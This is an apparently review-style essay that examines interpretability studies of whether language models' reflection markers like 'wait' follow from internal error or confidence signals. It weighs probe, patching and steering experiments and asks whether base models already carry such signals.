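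The most useful comparison is among wrong answers, because correctness can't explain why the model rejects some and not others. Among these, the probe predicted which answers the model would reject with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of the model's stated confidence and the probability it had assigned to its answer. The paper also gives 0.892 for the separation between detected and undetected errors. The answer's probability alone was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.481, so first-order confidence can't explain which errors the model caught.

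Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the result either. Kumaran and colleagues trained another probe to estimate how reliably the model knows the answer to a question. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the verdict probe's, with a cosine similarity of 0.007. After they controlled for this estimate, the newline state still helped predict which answers the model would change.

### Restoring the signal

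Kumaran and colleagues tested causation with activation patching on 1,000 questions. They first replaced the embedding of each answer token in the verification prompt (the vector that enters the first layer) with an average. The model could then hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Next, they restored the original hidden state at one token and one layer, leaving the answer embeddings averaged.

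| What they restored | Layer | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, answer intact | – | 1.17 |
| Nothing, answer scrambled | – | 0.09 |
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 |
| Newline after the answer | 30 | 0.89 |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 |

Restoring the state at the newline recovered $(0.89 - 0.09)/(1.17 - 0.09) \approx 74\%$ of the lost ability. A probe could also predict the verdict at some later tokens, including the one right after the newline, but restoring the state at those tokens had no effect at any layer. So a probe can read the same information at two neighbouring tokens even when only one of them influences the verdict.

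When Kumaran and colleagues removed the newline's state by replacing it with an average state and left everything else intact, $d'$ changed by no more than 0.062. Removing the last answer token's state reduced $d'$ to −0.21 at layer 22. At layer 27, $d'$ was 0.82 without the answer token's state and 0.31 without either state. The newline apparently carries a second copy of the information, which matters only when the copy at the answer token is damaged. Removing a signal at one token can therefore leave behaviour unchanged even though the model uses that signal.

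Restoring the newline brings back everything at that token, which may include the answer itself as well as an evaluation of it. Later layers could then evaluate the recovered answer by comparing it with the question. To separate these possibilities, a researcher could restore only the part of the state that lies along the probe's direction. If that also restored $d'$, the effect would come from the evaluation already present at the newline.

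Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results, and the main probing results also held on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The experiment provides the best causal evidence so far that an internal evaluation of an answer affects how a language model judges it. It doesn't show whether such an evaluation triggers "wait", because the model was asked for every verdict and had to either accept or reject the answer. A model in the middle of a solution chooses among thousands of next tokens and may continue without judging its answer. Tsui's steering of the conversational role suggests that whether a model corrects its own text depends on something besides detection.

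The tasks also involved no chain of thought. Kumaran and colleagues chose factual questions so that the models would have no reasoning to revisit, and neither was a reasoning model. They hypothesize that reasoning models may have learned to use the same signal at intermediate answers to start backtracking.

### Four attempts to make an error signal useful

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* seems to suggest the opposite, but it measured effects on accuracy, not on how often the models reflected. Yuan and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a solution is wrong, then tried four ways of using the signal, with little success. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

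They first steered Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B while the models generated solutions. With $\hat w$ as the probe's error direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced each hidden state by

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w.$$

The smaller model's accuracy was 53% without steering and 47% to 56% with it. The larger model's accuracy was 60% without steering and 60% to 64% with it.

This formula multiplies each state's component along $\hat w$ by $1 - \alpha$, so it doesn't move every state away from error. At $\alpha = 1$ the component disappears, which removes any difference between promising and faulty solutions. At $\alpha = 2$ it changes sign, so a state with a component of −3 ends up at 3, which raises an error reading that had been low. At $\alpha = 8$ the component is multiplied by −7. A fairer test would shift all states by the same amount towards the average for correct solutions.

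In another test, Yuan and colleagues generated up to 12 solutions per problem and selected the one with the lowest error score. With 12 solutions, this gave 62% accuracy in the smaller model, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. In the larger model, selecting by error score gave 70%, compared with 72% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. At least one of the 12 solutions was correct for 88% of problems in the smaller model and 91% in the larger one.

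This experiment tests how well the probe distinguishes solutions to the same problem, and its weak result fits the modest differences that the within-problem comparison found. Because the experiment changes no hidden states, neither a weak nor a strong result could show whether the signal causes reflection.

They also asked the models to revise their solutions. Requesting a revision every time reduced accuracy by 3 points in both models. Requesting one only after answers the researchers knew were wrong raised accuracy by just 1 point. Accuracy is therefore a weak test of the trigger in these models, because even an internal signal that prompted a recheck after every error might raise it very little.

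### What incoherent output can show

The last experiment used problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Yuan and colleagues took hidden states from a successful solution and either substituted them for the states in a new attempt or blended the two. They also tested subtracting the error direction. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
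|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 33 |
| Replace with states from a right solution | 35 | 33 |
| Blend, 30% from the right solution | 52 | 20 |
| Blend, 50% from the right solution | 0 | 7 |
| Subtract the error direction, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 65 | 47 |
| Subtract the error direction, $\alpha = 2$ | 61 | 47 |

Yuan and colleagues regard the collapse after blending as their strongest evidence that the signal isn't causal. But a hidden state also represents which words and numbers the model has just processed. Two solutions to the same problem usually contain different words at the same position, so a half-and-half blend may not correspond to any text the model has processed. That would explain why the 3-billion-parameter model did worse with a blend than with full replacement. If the output is incoherent, we can't tell whether a weaker error signal would have led to fewer reflections.

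Subtracting the error direction is a narrower change, and the larger model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. That is probably only two more right answers out of 15, so it is weak evidence against the conclusion. The sample sizes are inferred from the percentages, which all match fractions of 15 for the larger model and 23 for the smaller one.

In all four experiments, the outcome depends on whether the model can repair its reasoning, which is separate from whether the signal triggers a reflection. If the invented model A never repaired a wrong answer, removing its error signal would reduce the share of answers followed by "wait" from 40% to zero but leave accuracy at 50%. Judged by accuracy, the signal would appear to register errors without affecting what the model does, even though it causes every reflection.

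These instruction-tuned models, with their numbered steps, weren't well suited to a count of markers anyway.

### Steering confidence changes the next word

Cheng and colleagues added or subtracted their confidence direction at the last token of a sentence that proposes an answer, and measured how the probability of a marker as the next word changed. They tested 500 proposals per model, about half of them final.

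Pushing the state towards low confidence raised the probability of a marker by 0.36 in Olmo 3 32B, 0.42 in Qwen3 32B and 0.40 in the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. Pushing it towards high confidence lowered the probability by 0.22, 0.22 and 0.34 respectively.

They compared this with two directions more directly related to whether the model stops or reflects. The stopping direction separates final proposals from earlier ones, and the marker direction separates states where a marker is likely from states where it isn't. The table shows how much the probability of a marker and the stated confidence (from 0 to 9) differ between pushing the state one way along each direction and pushing it the other way.

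| Direction | Marker: Olmo 3 | Marker: Qwen3 | Marker: distilled | Confidence: Olmo 3 | Confidence: Qwen3 | Confidence: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Confidence, matched for position | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Stopping | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Marker | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

All the directions change the marker, but only the confidence directions also change stated confidence by much. We would expect this if confidence comes before the switch in the causal chain, since changing a cause should change its effect but not the reverse. The words associated with the directions also fit this order. In Olmo 3, the low-confidence end corresponds to words such as "questionable", while the end of the stopping direction that favours continuing corresponds to "However" and "But".

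Position in the trace explains little of the direction's effect on the marker. When Cheng and colleagues chose high- and low-confidence proposals from similar positions, the difference in average position shrank by 83%, but the direction kept 89% of its effect.

They also compared steering with rewording, using proposals after which the model had originally written a marker. Replacing the proposal with a confidently worded sentence hardly changed the probability of a marker, which rose by about 1% in two models and fell by 6% in the distilled one. Steering towards confidence at full strength reduced the probability by 48% to 71%. A confident tone alone evidently does not stop these models from reflecting.

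Doubtful wording had a larger effect. When Cheng and colleagues replaced proposals just before the end of the reasoning with hedged sentences containing the same answer, the probability of a marker rose by 30% to 33%, about as much as with half-strength steering towards low confidence. Hedged wording can therefore trigger reflection even when the answer stays the same. This could be lexical cueing, or the hedge may lower the model's internal confidence, which then triggers the marker. Measuring confidence again after the replacement would help distinguish these explanations.

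The effects extended beyond the next word. When Cheng and colleagues kept steering after an earlier proposal, adding confidence led the models to propose 4.2 fewer answers on average and shortened their reasoning by about 1,300 tokens. Reducing confidence led them to propose 4.8 more answers on average and lengthened their reasoning by about 2,500 tokens. Accuracy changed little at the selected steering strengths.

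This is good evidence that changing internal confidence can change how often a model reflects, but it doesn't show that the model normally reflects for this reason. In the single-token tests, the added vector was as long as an average hidden state. If the vector were perpendicular to the state, adding it would turn the state by 45 degrees, which may be far more than confidence varies within a trace. Cheng and colleagues also warn that models may not naturally use the direction as much as steering does.

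This is also still a test of confidence rather than error, because the labels for the states came from the models' reported confidence and did not use correctness. Since most traces repeat a single answer, many high- and low-confidence proposals must contain the same answer at different stages of checking. The direction may therefore represent how well the model has checked an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

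### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have shifted a correctness direction in a full-size reasoning model just before a marker could appear and measured how often the marker appears. Cheng and colleagues measured how often it appears but shifted a different direction. Zhang and colleagues had a correctness probe for reasoning models but used it only to decide when to stop generation.

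Nwadike and colleagues steered their 3-million-parameter puzzle model along correctness directions. They built the directions in three ways, including one that directly optimised a vector to make the right final answer more likely. They varied the location, timing and strength of the steering, for a total of 236 conditions. No method consistently improved the answers. Steering attention heads fixed at most 5 of 256 problems, and the interventions that did so spoiled 3 or 4 others.

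They also counted how often the model wrote its backtracking marker. Steering raised the count in some cases and lowered it in others, with no common pattern across methods and locations. This is evidence against a simple link between correctness and backtracking in this model, but its training did little to teach one. In one training trace, the target is 202 and the solution starts with 8 × 25 = 200, which leaves a 2 to add. The trace backtracks anyway, tries 6 × 25 and 6 × 50, then returns to 8 × 25 and finishes. A search procedure generated these traces using rough estimates of which moves were promising, so the model learned to backtrack from good positions as well as from dead ends.

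A better test would use a reasoning model. A researcher could collect right and wrong answers that the model gave to the same problems, and take the difference between their average hidden states at the end of each answer. On new problems, the researcher would stop the model at the end of its answer, before any marker, and shift the hidden state along the direction of this difference. The researcher would then record the probability of a marker and how often reflections appear in full continuations.

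The shift has to come after the layers that compute whether the answer is right, but early enough for later layers to respond to it. A shift in the final layer might change the marker rate only because the correctness direction overlaps with the output vector for "wait".

Random directions of the same length would show how much any disturbance of that size affects the marker. A marker direction, fitted to predict "wait" using only correct answers or only incorrect ones, would show the effect of pushing the model directly towards the word. The researcher should also remove the marker direction from the correctness direction and repeat the test. If the effect remains, it isn't just a push towards the word. If it disappears, the result is ambiguous, because a model that always reflects on detected errors might represent the error and the coming marker along nearly the same direction.

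The shift should be no larger than the natural difference. Let $s = \hat v \cdot h$ be the state's position along the correctness direction, with $\hat v$ pointing towards error. The natural difference is

$$\delta = \bar s_{\text{wrong}} - \bar s_{\text{right}},$$

measured between answers to the same problem. Adding $\delta \hat v$ after a right answer gives it the reading of an average wrong answer, though the text is still correct.

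Suppose a model writes "wait" after 25% of its right answers and 55% of its wrong ones. If the shift raises the rate after right answers to 45%, while random shifts raise it to 28%, the direction accounts for about 17 points of that 30-point gap. The opposite shift after wrong answers should lower the rate by a similar amount. If it doesn't, the model may have a second copy of the signal elsewhere, as Gemma seems to at the last token of its answers. The researcher would then have to shift both together.

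The earlier controls for wording would still be necessary after a positive result, because the direction could represent visible cues. The previous section's four-way comparison of errors and mismatches would provide suitable texts.

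## What do base models already have?

For "wait" to follow a detected error, a model needs a tendency to write "wait", an internal error signal, and a link through which the signal makes "wait" more likely. A base model might have some of these without the others. It could represent "17 × 24 = 398" as wrong but continue without writing "wait", because the word rarely appears at such points in its training text. Or it could write "wait" after every multiplication, right or wrong. So when researchers report that reflection exists before reasoning training, it matters which of the three they found.

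### Where the word comes from

DeepSeek-V3-Base is the obvious model to examine, since DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from it. Liu and colleagues gave it 500 questions from the MATH training set, using R1-Zero's prompt template. They searched the responses for reflections, using both keywords and a language model's judgement, and found a fair number. In one response, an equation had no valid solution, and the model then looked for an error in its work. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it broke off after "This can be calculated as:" and wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

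The dead end is a good reason to look back, but in the second example the model had not yet written its calculation. The template may also have encouraged such passages, because it describes an assistant that reasons before answering.

Kou and colleagues measured how often 120 released models and training checkpoints use "wait". They mainly found that models rarely pick up the word from zero-RL but usually pick it up from training text. The table shows some of the models' training histories, with MATH-500 accuracy in per cent and uses of "wait" per thousand tokens.

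| Model | Training stage | Accuracy, before → after | "Wait", before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 10.8 → 91.4 | 0 → below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zero-RL | 16.9 → 76.0 | below 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL | 71.2 → 79.0 | below 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Trace fine-tuning | 35.8 → 89.5 | below 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1 → 35.7 | 0.04 → 4.03 |
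| OLMo-3 7B | Zero-RL | 52.3 → 84.9 | 5.07 → 12.68 |

Part of Open-Reasoner-Zero's large gain probably comes from learning to answer in the right format, because its base model scores badly with that prompt template. Still, the trained model wrote "wait" only 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens, and other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" didn't replace it.

OLMo-3 started writing "wait" during mid-training, when its developers added reasoning traces to the data. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from near zero in the same stage, so it is hard to tell whether the model learned to write "wait" as a habit or learned it together with the ability to notice mistakes.

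Developers fine-tuned 14 models on traces, starting from base models that didn't use "wait". Only OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B still rarely used the word afterward. It wrote "wait" 0.2 times per thousand tokens, while it opened sentences with "but" 98.3 times and with "perhaps" 28.1 times. Which marker a model uses seems to depend on the traces.

### One exception and one erased marker

General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B is the only one of the 18 zero-RL runs in which "wait" clearly appeared. The model mostly uses it to open a sentence that corrects something, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Its base model had written "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. Kou and colleagues suspect the base model had learned the word from synthetic or reasoning data in pretraining but rarely used it. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base trained with the same recipe reached 0.04 uses per thousand tokens, just under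 the threshold of 0.05.

Reinforcement learning can amplify a word this rare. At the base model's rate, a training step that sampled 8,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each would contain about 18 uses of "wait", and the responses containing them could receive higher rewards. So reinforcement learning may still be able to amplify a word that is missing from a test of a few hundred thousand tokens. But in the other 17 runs, accuracy rose without the word becoming common.

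Reinforcement learning can also remove the marker. Kou and colleagues took the small mathematical model that they had taught to write "Wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. Afterwards the word did not appear once in about 3.1 million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also disappeared when the researchers raised the limit on response length from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens, which makes it less likely that the training removed "Wait" simply by favouring shorter responses. That was a possibility because almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the original limit and earned no reward.

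Reinforcement learning may discard a marker that has no connection to errors and keep one that does, but these two cases don't establish this. The seeded "Wait" came from correct solutions, so it probably had little connection to errors, although a correct solution can include mistakes and their corrections. In OLMo-3, the base model's "wait" was already more common after planted errors than after correct steps, and the released training run made the word more frequent.

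Two other results weaken this explanation. When the 512 solutions opened their sentences with the neutral word "Next", reinforcement learning removed most of those openings too, leaving about 12%. And when Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with a version of their own recipe, the rate of "wait" fell to 0.81 times its original level, whereas it rose to 1.58 times in the released run. The training recipe therefore affects how often "wait" appears, even from the same starting model.

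### Which models count as base models?

Liu and colleagues found reflections in nearly all the base models they tested, half of which were Qwen2.5 models, while Kou and colleagues found almost no "wait" in Qwen2.5 base models. These findings are compatible because a model can reflect without using the word "wait", and Liu and colleagues also counted reflections with other wordings. The absence of "wait" is therefore only weak evidence that a base model never reflects.

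Whether a base model uses "wait" also depends on the test. OLMo-3's gap between grade-school word problems and MMLU-Pro already existed before zero-RL, when the base model wrote "wait" 4.62 times per thousand tokens on the word problems and 0.03 times on MMLU-Pro. With a threshold of 0.05, it counts as having the marker only on the word problems.

Developers have also made the term "base model" less informative by adding reasoning data to pretraining. Kou and colleagues measured 4.95 uses of "wait" per thousand tokens in MiMo-7B-Base and 4.18 in SmolLM3-3B-Base, both trained partly on reasoning data. The rate was between 0.93 and 1.96 in the newer Qwen3.5 base models. If a base model was trained on reasoning data, finding "wait" before reinforcement learning may show only that developers introduced reasoning traces earlier.

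Ordinary question-and-answer text can have a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models questions without a template, the models answered every time instead of continuing the question as text. The researchers suspect that Qwen trained the models on questions joined to their answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered such questions least often of the models tested, so it seems closer to a pure text predictor, which makes its reflections more interesting.

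Some researchers also use "base model" for the model their own training starts from, even if it has already had other training. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for text and images. That model already used expressions such as "re-evaluate" and "re-check" before reinforcement learning, and one model trained from it used them about twice as often. Responses with these expressions were right about 20% of the time before the training and 19% after it. The wording therefore came before that round of reinforcement learning, but it may not have come from pretraining alone.

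### Correcting errors during pretraining

An error signal could develop even in a model that rarely writes "wait". *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) looks for behavioural evidence of this in 40 training checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of open models with 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each checkpoint a question and faulty reasoning, added "Wait," and let the model continue. They built six sets of these problems from tests of mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge.

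Each set had two versions. In one, the faulty reasoning came from outside the model, mostly from another language model that had inserted small errors into correct solutions. In the other, it was the checkpoint's own wrong solution. To compare checkpoints fairly, the researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered incorrectly.

DeepSeek-V3 judged whether each continuation recognised a mistake. According to human labels on three of the problem sets, 95% to 100% of the reflections it flagged were real, but it missed 24% to 39% of all real reflections.

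When the errors came from outside the model, accuracy rose with the amount of pretraining, and its correlation with the logarithm of training compute averaged 0.76 across the six sets. Explicit reflections also became more common. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint trained on only 38 billion tokens continued "Wait," with "42.6 is not a whole number", a relevant objection because the problem's answer had to be a whole number.

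The paper reports reflection on errors from outside the model in 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single corrected example was enough for a combination to count, and the largest set has more than 9,000 problems. Every right answer also counted as reflection, even if the model never mentioned an error, so the count includes what Jia and Mu call silent bypass.

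Explicit objections are better evidence that a model has noticed something, but the test does not include matching correct solutions. A model might learn during pretraining that an objection usually follows "Wait," and then write one whether or not the reasoning is wrong. Objections would then become more frequent even if the model were no better at detecting errors. This is a realistic possibility because "Wait," seemed to prompt the OLMo-3 base model to make needless revisions even after correct steps.

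The results on the models' own mistakes have the same problem, because every solution in these sets is wrong. Explicit reflections again became more common with pretraining (correlations of 0.49 to 0.88), while accuracy improved less reliably (0.09 to 0.69). The researchers suggest that models learn to recognise errors before they learn to correct them, but a model that objected after every "Wait," would produce the same pattern.

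### What the added word does

On one set of word problems, Essential AI's researchers compared three endings for the faulty reasoning: no added words, "Wait," and "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy rose during pretraining even with no added words. The results with "Wait," closely followed a simple formula,

$$\text{acc}_{\text{wait}} = e \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\cdot \text{acc}_{\text{silent}}.$$

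$e$ is how often the model explicitly reflects after "Wait,", $\text{acc}_{\text{told}}$ is its accuracy when the text includes an admission of a mistake, and $\text{acc}_{\text{silent}}$ is the share of problems it solves without comment when nothing follows the faulty reasoning. With invented values of 0.4 for $e$ and 60% and 20% for the two accuracies, the formula gives $0.4 \times 60 + 0.6 \times 20 = 36\%$.

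Once a model begins to reflect explicitly, it does about as well as when the text has already admitted the error. Performance improves during pretraining partly because "Wait," leads to explicit reflection more often. In this experiment, the word comes before the model recognizes the error, so it may prompt the model to look for a mistake it had not yet detected, which would be the reverse of an error signal producing "wait".

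Because the researchers added the word, the experiment can't show what would make a base model write it. Kou and colleagues found 0.16 uses per thousand tokens in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model and none in the models its developers trained from it. The OLMo-2 base models can therefore correct some errors even though they rarely write the word on their own.

### Instruction-tuned models as substitutes

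A probe could provide more direct evidence of an error signal in a base model, but the correctness probes in earlier sections come mainly from reasoning and instruction-tuned models. They don't establish whether pretraining alone produces such a signal.

Yang and colleagues compared distilled models with instruction-tuned models rather than base models because a base model may fail to follow the question, which would make the comparison unfair. That is a good reason for comparing the models' own answers this way. It matters less for hidden states, because a researcher can feed the same written solution to both models and read the states without either having to answer.

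The choice limits what their internal comparison can show. Yang and colleagues used the silhouette score to measure how clearly each layer's hidden states separate puzzles by difficulty. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when each group is compact and far from the others. In two instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from about −0.01 in the early layers to between 0.007 and 0.010. In the distilled models of the same sizes, it fell to −0.029 and −0.045 in a late layer.

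They conclude that reasoning models blur the difference between easy and hard problems in their later layers. But all these scores are close to zero, so along the axis they measured, the difficulty levels overlap heavily in both kinds of model. Even if the difference is real, it could come from instruction tuning in one model, distillation in the other, or both. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of correctness probes has the same limitation.

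Another of their measurements is more relevant to the link between hidden states and markers. At the start of each sentence, Yang and colleagues added up the probabilities of conversational openers such as "Wait" and "Hmm" ($P_A$) and of plain openers such as "First" and "Calculate" ($P_R$), and computed approximately

$$\log \frac{P_A}{P_R}.$$

The average rose with puzzle difficulty in both kinds of model. In the instruction-tuned models it stayed below zero, so the plain openers remained more likely. A model that rarely writes "wait" can therefore still give such words more probability on harder puzzles. This suggests a weak link between difficulty and reflective wording without distillation, but it isn't evidence about errors, and the models had already been instruction-tuned.

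### States that come before a reflection

In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states before "wait" in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the pretrained model they treat as its starting point. They found reflections in only about 0.6% of the pretrained model's responses on MATH-500. In one of these responses, a numbered step begins with "Reconsider" instead of "wait".

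Zhu and colleagues then took text from the reasoning model, cut it off just before "wait", and let the pretrained model continue. The pretrained model now reflected in 18.6% of cases. They describe this as a hidden capacity for reflection. The reasoning model's rate was almost 100%, but this is expected because every text was cut off where that model had written "wait".

A pretrained model predicts how a text will continue, so it may have reflected because the text sounded like someone talking to themselves. The published example trace opens with "Okay, so I need to" and contains several earlier uses of "wait". Its first "Wait" follows a division by zero, which is a real problem, but a later one follows the correct answer. If the pretrained model continued both passages with "wait", only the first would suggest an error signal. To separate the causes, researchers would need to cut the same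 traces at points where the reasoning model had not reflected, and compare right steps with wrong ones.

The comparison of hidden states controls better for surface form. Zhu and colleagues took the state at the last token before a reflection, which is often a full stop or closing bracket. They compared it with states at the same kind of token where no reflection followed within 100 tokens, so the end of a sentence alone can't explain a difference between them. In both models, a two-dimensional map of the states at layer 15 of 28 shows two separate groups.

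The map doesn't measure how well the groups separate on new text, and reducing thousands of dimensions to two can make clusters look more distinct than they are. Even when the token is matched, the two groups could differ in position, in hesitant wording or in whether an answer has just appeared. For example, one full stop might follow a long calculation and another might follow "Okay, so I need to convert the point".

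### Steering a pretrained model

Zhu and colleagues averaged the hidden states in each group and used the difference, $v$, for steering. They replaced each state with

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v\,(h \cdot v).$$

Like Yuan and colleagues' formula, this rescales the state's component along the direction, here by a factor of $1 + \alpha\lVert v\rVert^2$. A positive $\alpha$ therefore strengthens whatever tendency the state already has, rather than pushing every state towards reflection.

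The table shows results on MATH-500, with accuracy in per cent and average length in tokens.

| Model | Steering | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None → strengthened | 27.5 → 36.9 | 1,515 → 1,836 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None → strengthened | 44.8 → 56.8 | 1,294 → 2,671 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 7B | None → strengthened | 92.7 → 93.5 | 3,585 → 8,959 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 7B | None → weakened | 92.7 → 91.2 | 3,585 → 2,439 |

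The gains in the pretrained models are large, but accuracy and length are indirect measures of reflection. Steering may have made the models write out more steps or finish answers that they would otherwise have abandoned. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same kind of steering tripled the length of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses but lowered its accuracy from 16.2% to 14.8%. Counting how often the models reflect after right and wrong steps would reveal much more about the link between reflection and errors.

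Zhu and colleagues also checked whether their direction simply represents the word "wait". The direction had little similarity to the word's embedding, while directions from mathematics and science questions were very similar to each other. So it seems to represent something more general than the word, which could be doubt, a hesitant style or the end of a calculation. The study lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as one of its pretrained models, although Meta had already tuned that model to follow instructions.

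### A direction from a base model

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a distilled model uses a representation already in its base. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base, Llama-3.1-8B. The distilled model wrote responses to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o labelled the backtracking sentences in those responses.

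They then fed the same responses to both models, so that differences in the text couldn't explain differences in the hidden states. For each model, they computed vectors by subtracting an overall average state from the average state shortly before a backtrack. The most effective vectors came from layer 10 and from tokens about 8 to 13 positions before the backtrack, usually near the start of the previous sentence.

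Reading the states this early avoids the weakness of Venhoff and colleagues' vectors, which included part of the reflection. But it may be too early to detect some errors. If the previous sentence is "So the product of 17 and 24 must therefore be 398", the state at the start of that sentence comes before the wrong number. The vector could still represent an earlier mistake, or difficulty or doubt that makes both a mistake and a backtrack more likely.

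When Ward and colleagues added the base model's vector to the distilled model's hidden states, the distilled model wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The distilled model's own vector had a comparable effect. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was about 0.74, whereas for unrelated directions in a space this large it is usually close to zero. The base model therefore already had a representation close to the one that steers backtracking after distillation.

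Neither vector made the base model backtrack, as measured by counts of "wait" and "hmm". Ward and colleagues conclude that distillation repurposes an existing representation by connecting it to a new behaviour. The result fits that conclusion, but the measure would have missed the steered base model reconsidering a step in other words, such as "this can't be right" or "let's verify". The experiment therefore can't distinguish a base model that lacks the connection from one that backtracks without using the two counted words.

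### Is it only a push towards "wait"?

A vector could make "wait" more frequent simply by pointing towards the output vector for that word. Ward and colleagues tested this with a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to an earlier layer. For a set $B$ of tokens containing "wait" or "but", they computed

$$s(v) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{k \in B} u_k \cdot v,$$

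where $u_k$ is the output vector of token $k$. A large positive score would mean that the steering vector directly raises the scores of these words.

The base model's layer-10 vector had no significant positive score. Vectors from later layers pointed towards the words but were less effective for steering. The layer-10 result is good evidence that the vector doesn't simply encode the word "wait". The vector could still represent hesitant style, which later layers could turn into "wait" without any direct overlap in layer 10.

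In other comparisons, the vector had a clearly larger effect than several alternatives, including the average hidden state and vectors for deduction and for setting up the problem, which supports the claim that the direction matters. But random noise also made "wait" more common, and the text seemed to remain coherent, so some reflections may be a response to almost any disturbance.

In ordinary responses, the direction did not reliably predict when the model would backtrack. It was active in many parts of the text, including some where no backtrack followed, and some backtracks occurred without it. Steering worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction may be one of several heuristics that together trigger backtracking. They studied only one pair of models and did not test whether the direction distinguishes wrong steps from right ones.

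### What a match with the base model shows

DeepSeek-V3-Base already reflects, so later reinforcement learning can't have created the behaviour in R1-Zero. The OLMo-3 checkpoints rule this out too for the zero-RL run that made "wait" so frequent. Reinforcement learning may still have changed how often the models reflect and what prompts them to do so. In OLMo-3, $d'$ for planted errors rose during zero-RL.

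Next-token prediction can teach a base model to write "wait" after mistakes it represents internally or after familiar phrases and positions. The reasoning model may have inherited the first pattern (inherited detection) or the second (inherited imitation). Both accounts predict "wait" before reinforcement learning, so finding it in the base model doesn't favor either.

The table shows what each account predicts about the three parts. A link here means that the marker depends on the error signal when the wording is otherwise matched.

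| Account | Marker in base | Error signal in base | Link in base | Link after reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited detection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inherited imitation | Yes | Either | No | No |
| Existing signal, newly connected | Either | Yes | No | Yes |
| Imitation learned from traces | No | Either | No | No |

A base model that writes "wait" and has an internal error signal may still be imitating its training text, because it might represent errors but write "wait" for other reasons. Testing whether the signal and the word are linked in the base model separates inherited detection from inherited imitation. If they aren't linked, the same test after further training shows whether the model connected an existing signal to "wait" or only learned the wording.

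The strongest evidence that reasoning models inherit error detection comes from the OLMo-3 base model, which wrote "wait" more than twice as often after planted errors as after correct steps. But mismatched numbers could explain part of that difference, and nobody has yet shown that an error signal causes it. The base model had also trained on reasoning traces in mid-training, so even a real link between error detection and "wait" might not come from pretraining on ordinary text.

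In Llama-3.1-8B, distillation seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. However, Ward and colleagues did not show that their direction represents error. If it represents hesitation or the end of a line of argument, the distilled model may have learned to write "wait" in response to a cue that the base model could already detect. This would be imitation, even though it uses an existing representation and passes the logit-lens check.

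The open OLMo-3 checkpoints would allow a better test. Researchers could give each checkpoint the same short calculations, varying errors and mismatched numbers separately, and train a correctness probe on problems simple enough for the pretrained model to solve. They could also measure the probability of "wait" directly, even when the model doesn't write it. If a wrong product raised that probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, and a correct product in the same wording did not, the link between errors and "wait" would already exist in a model that almost never uses the word. Steering each checkpoint along the probe's direction would show whether the error signal itself causes the increase, and at which stage of training it starts to.
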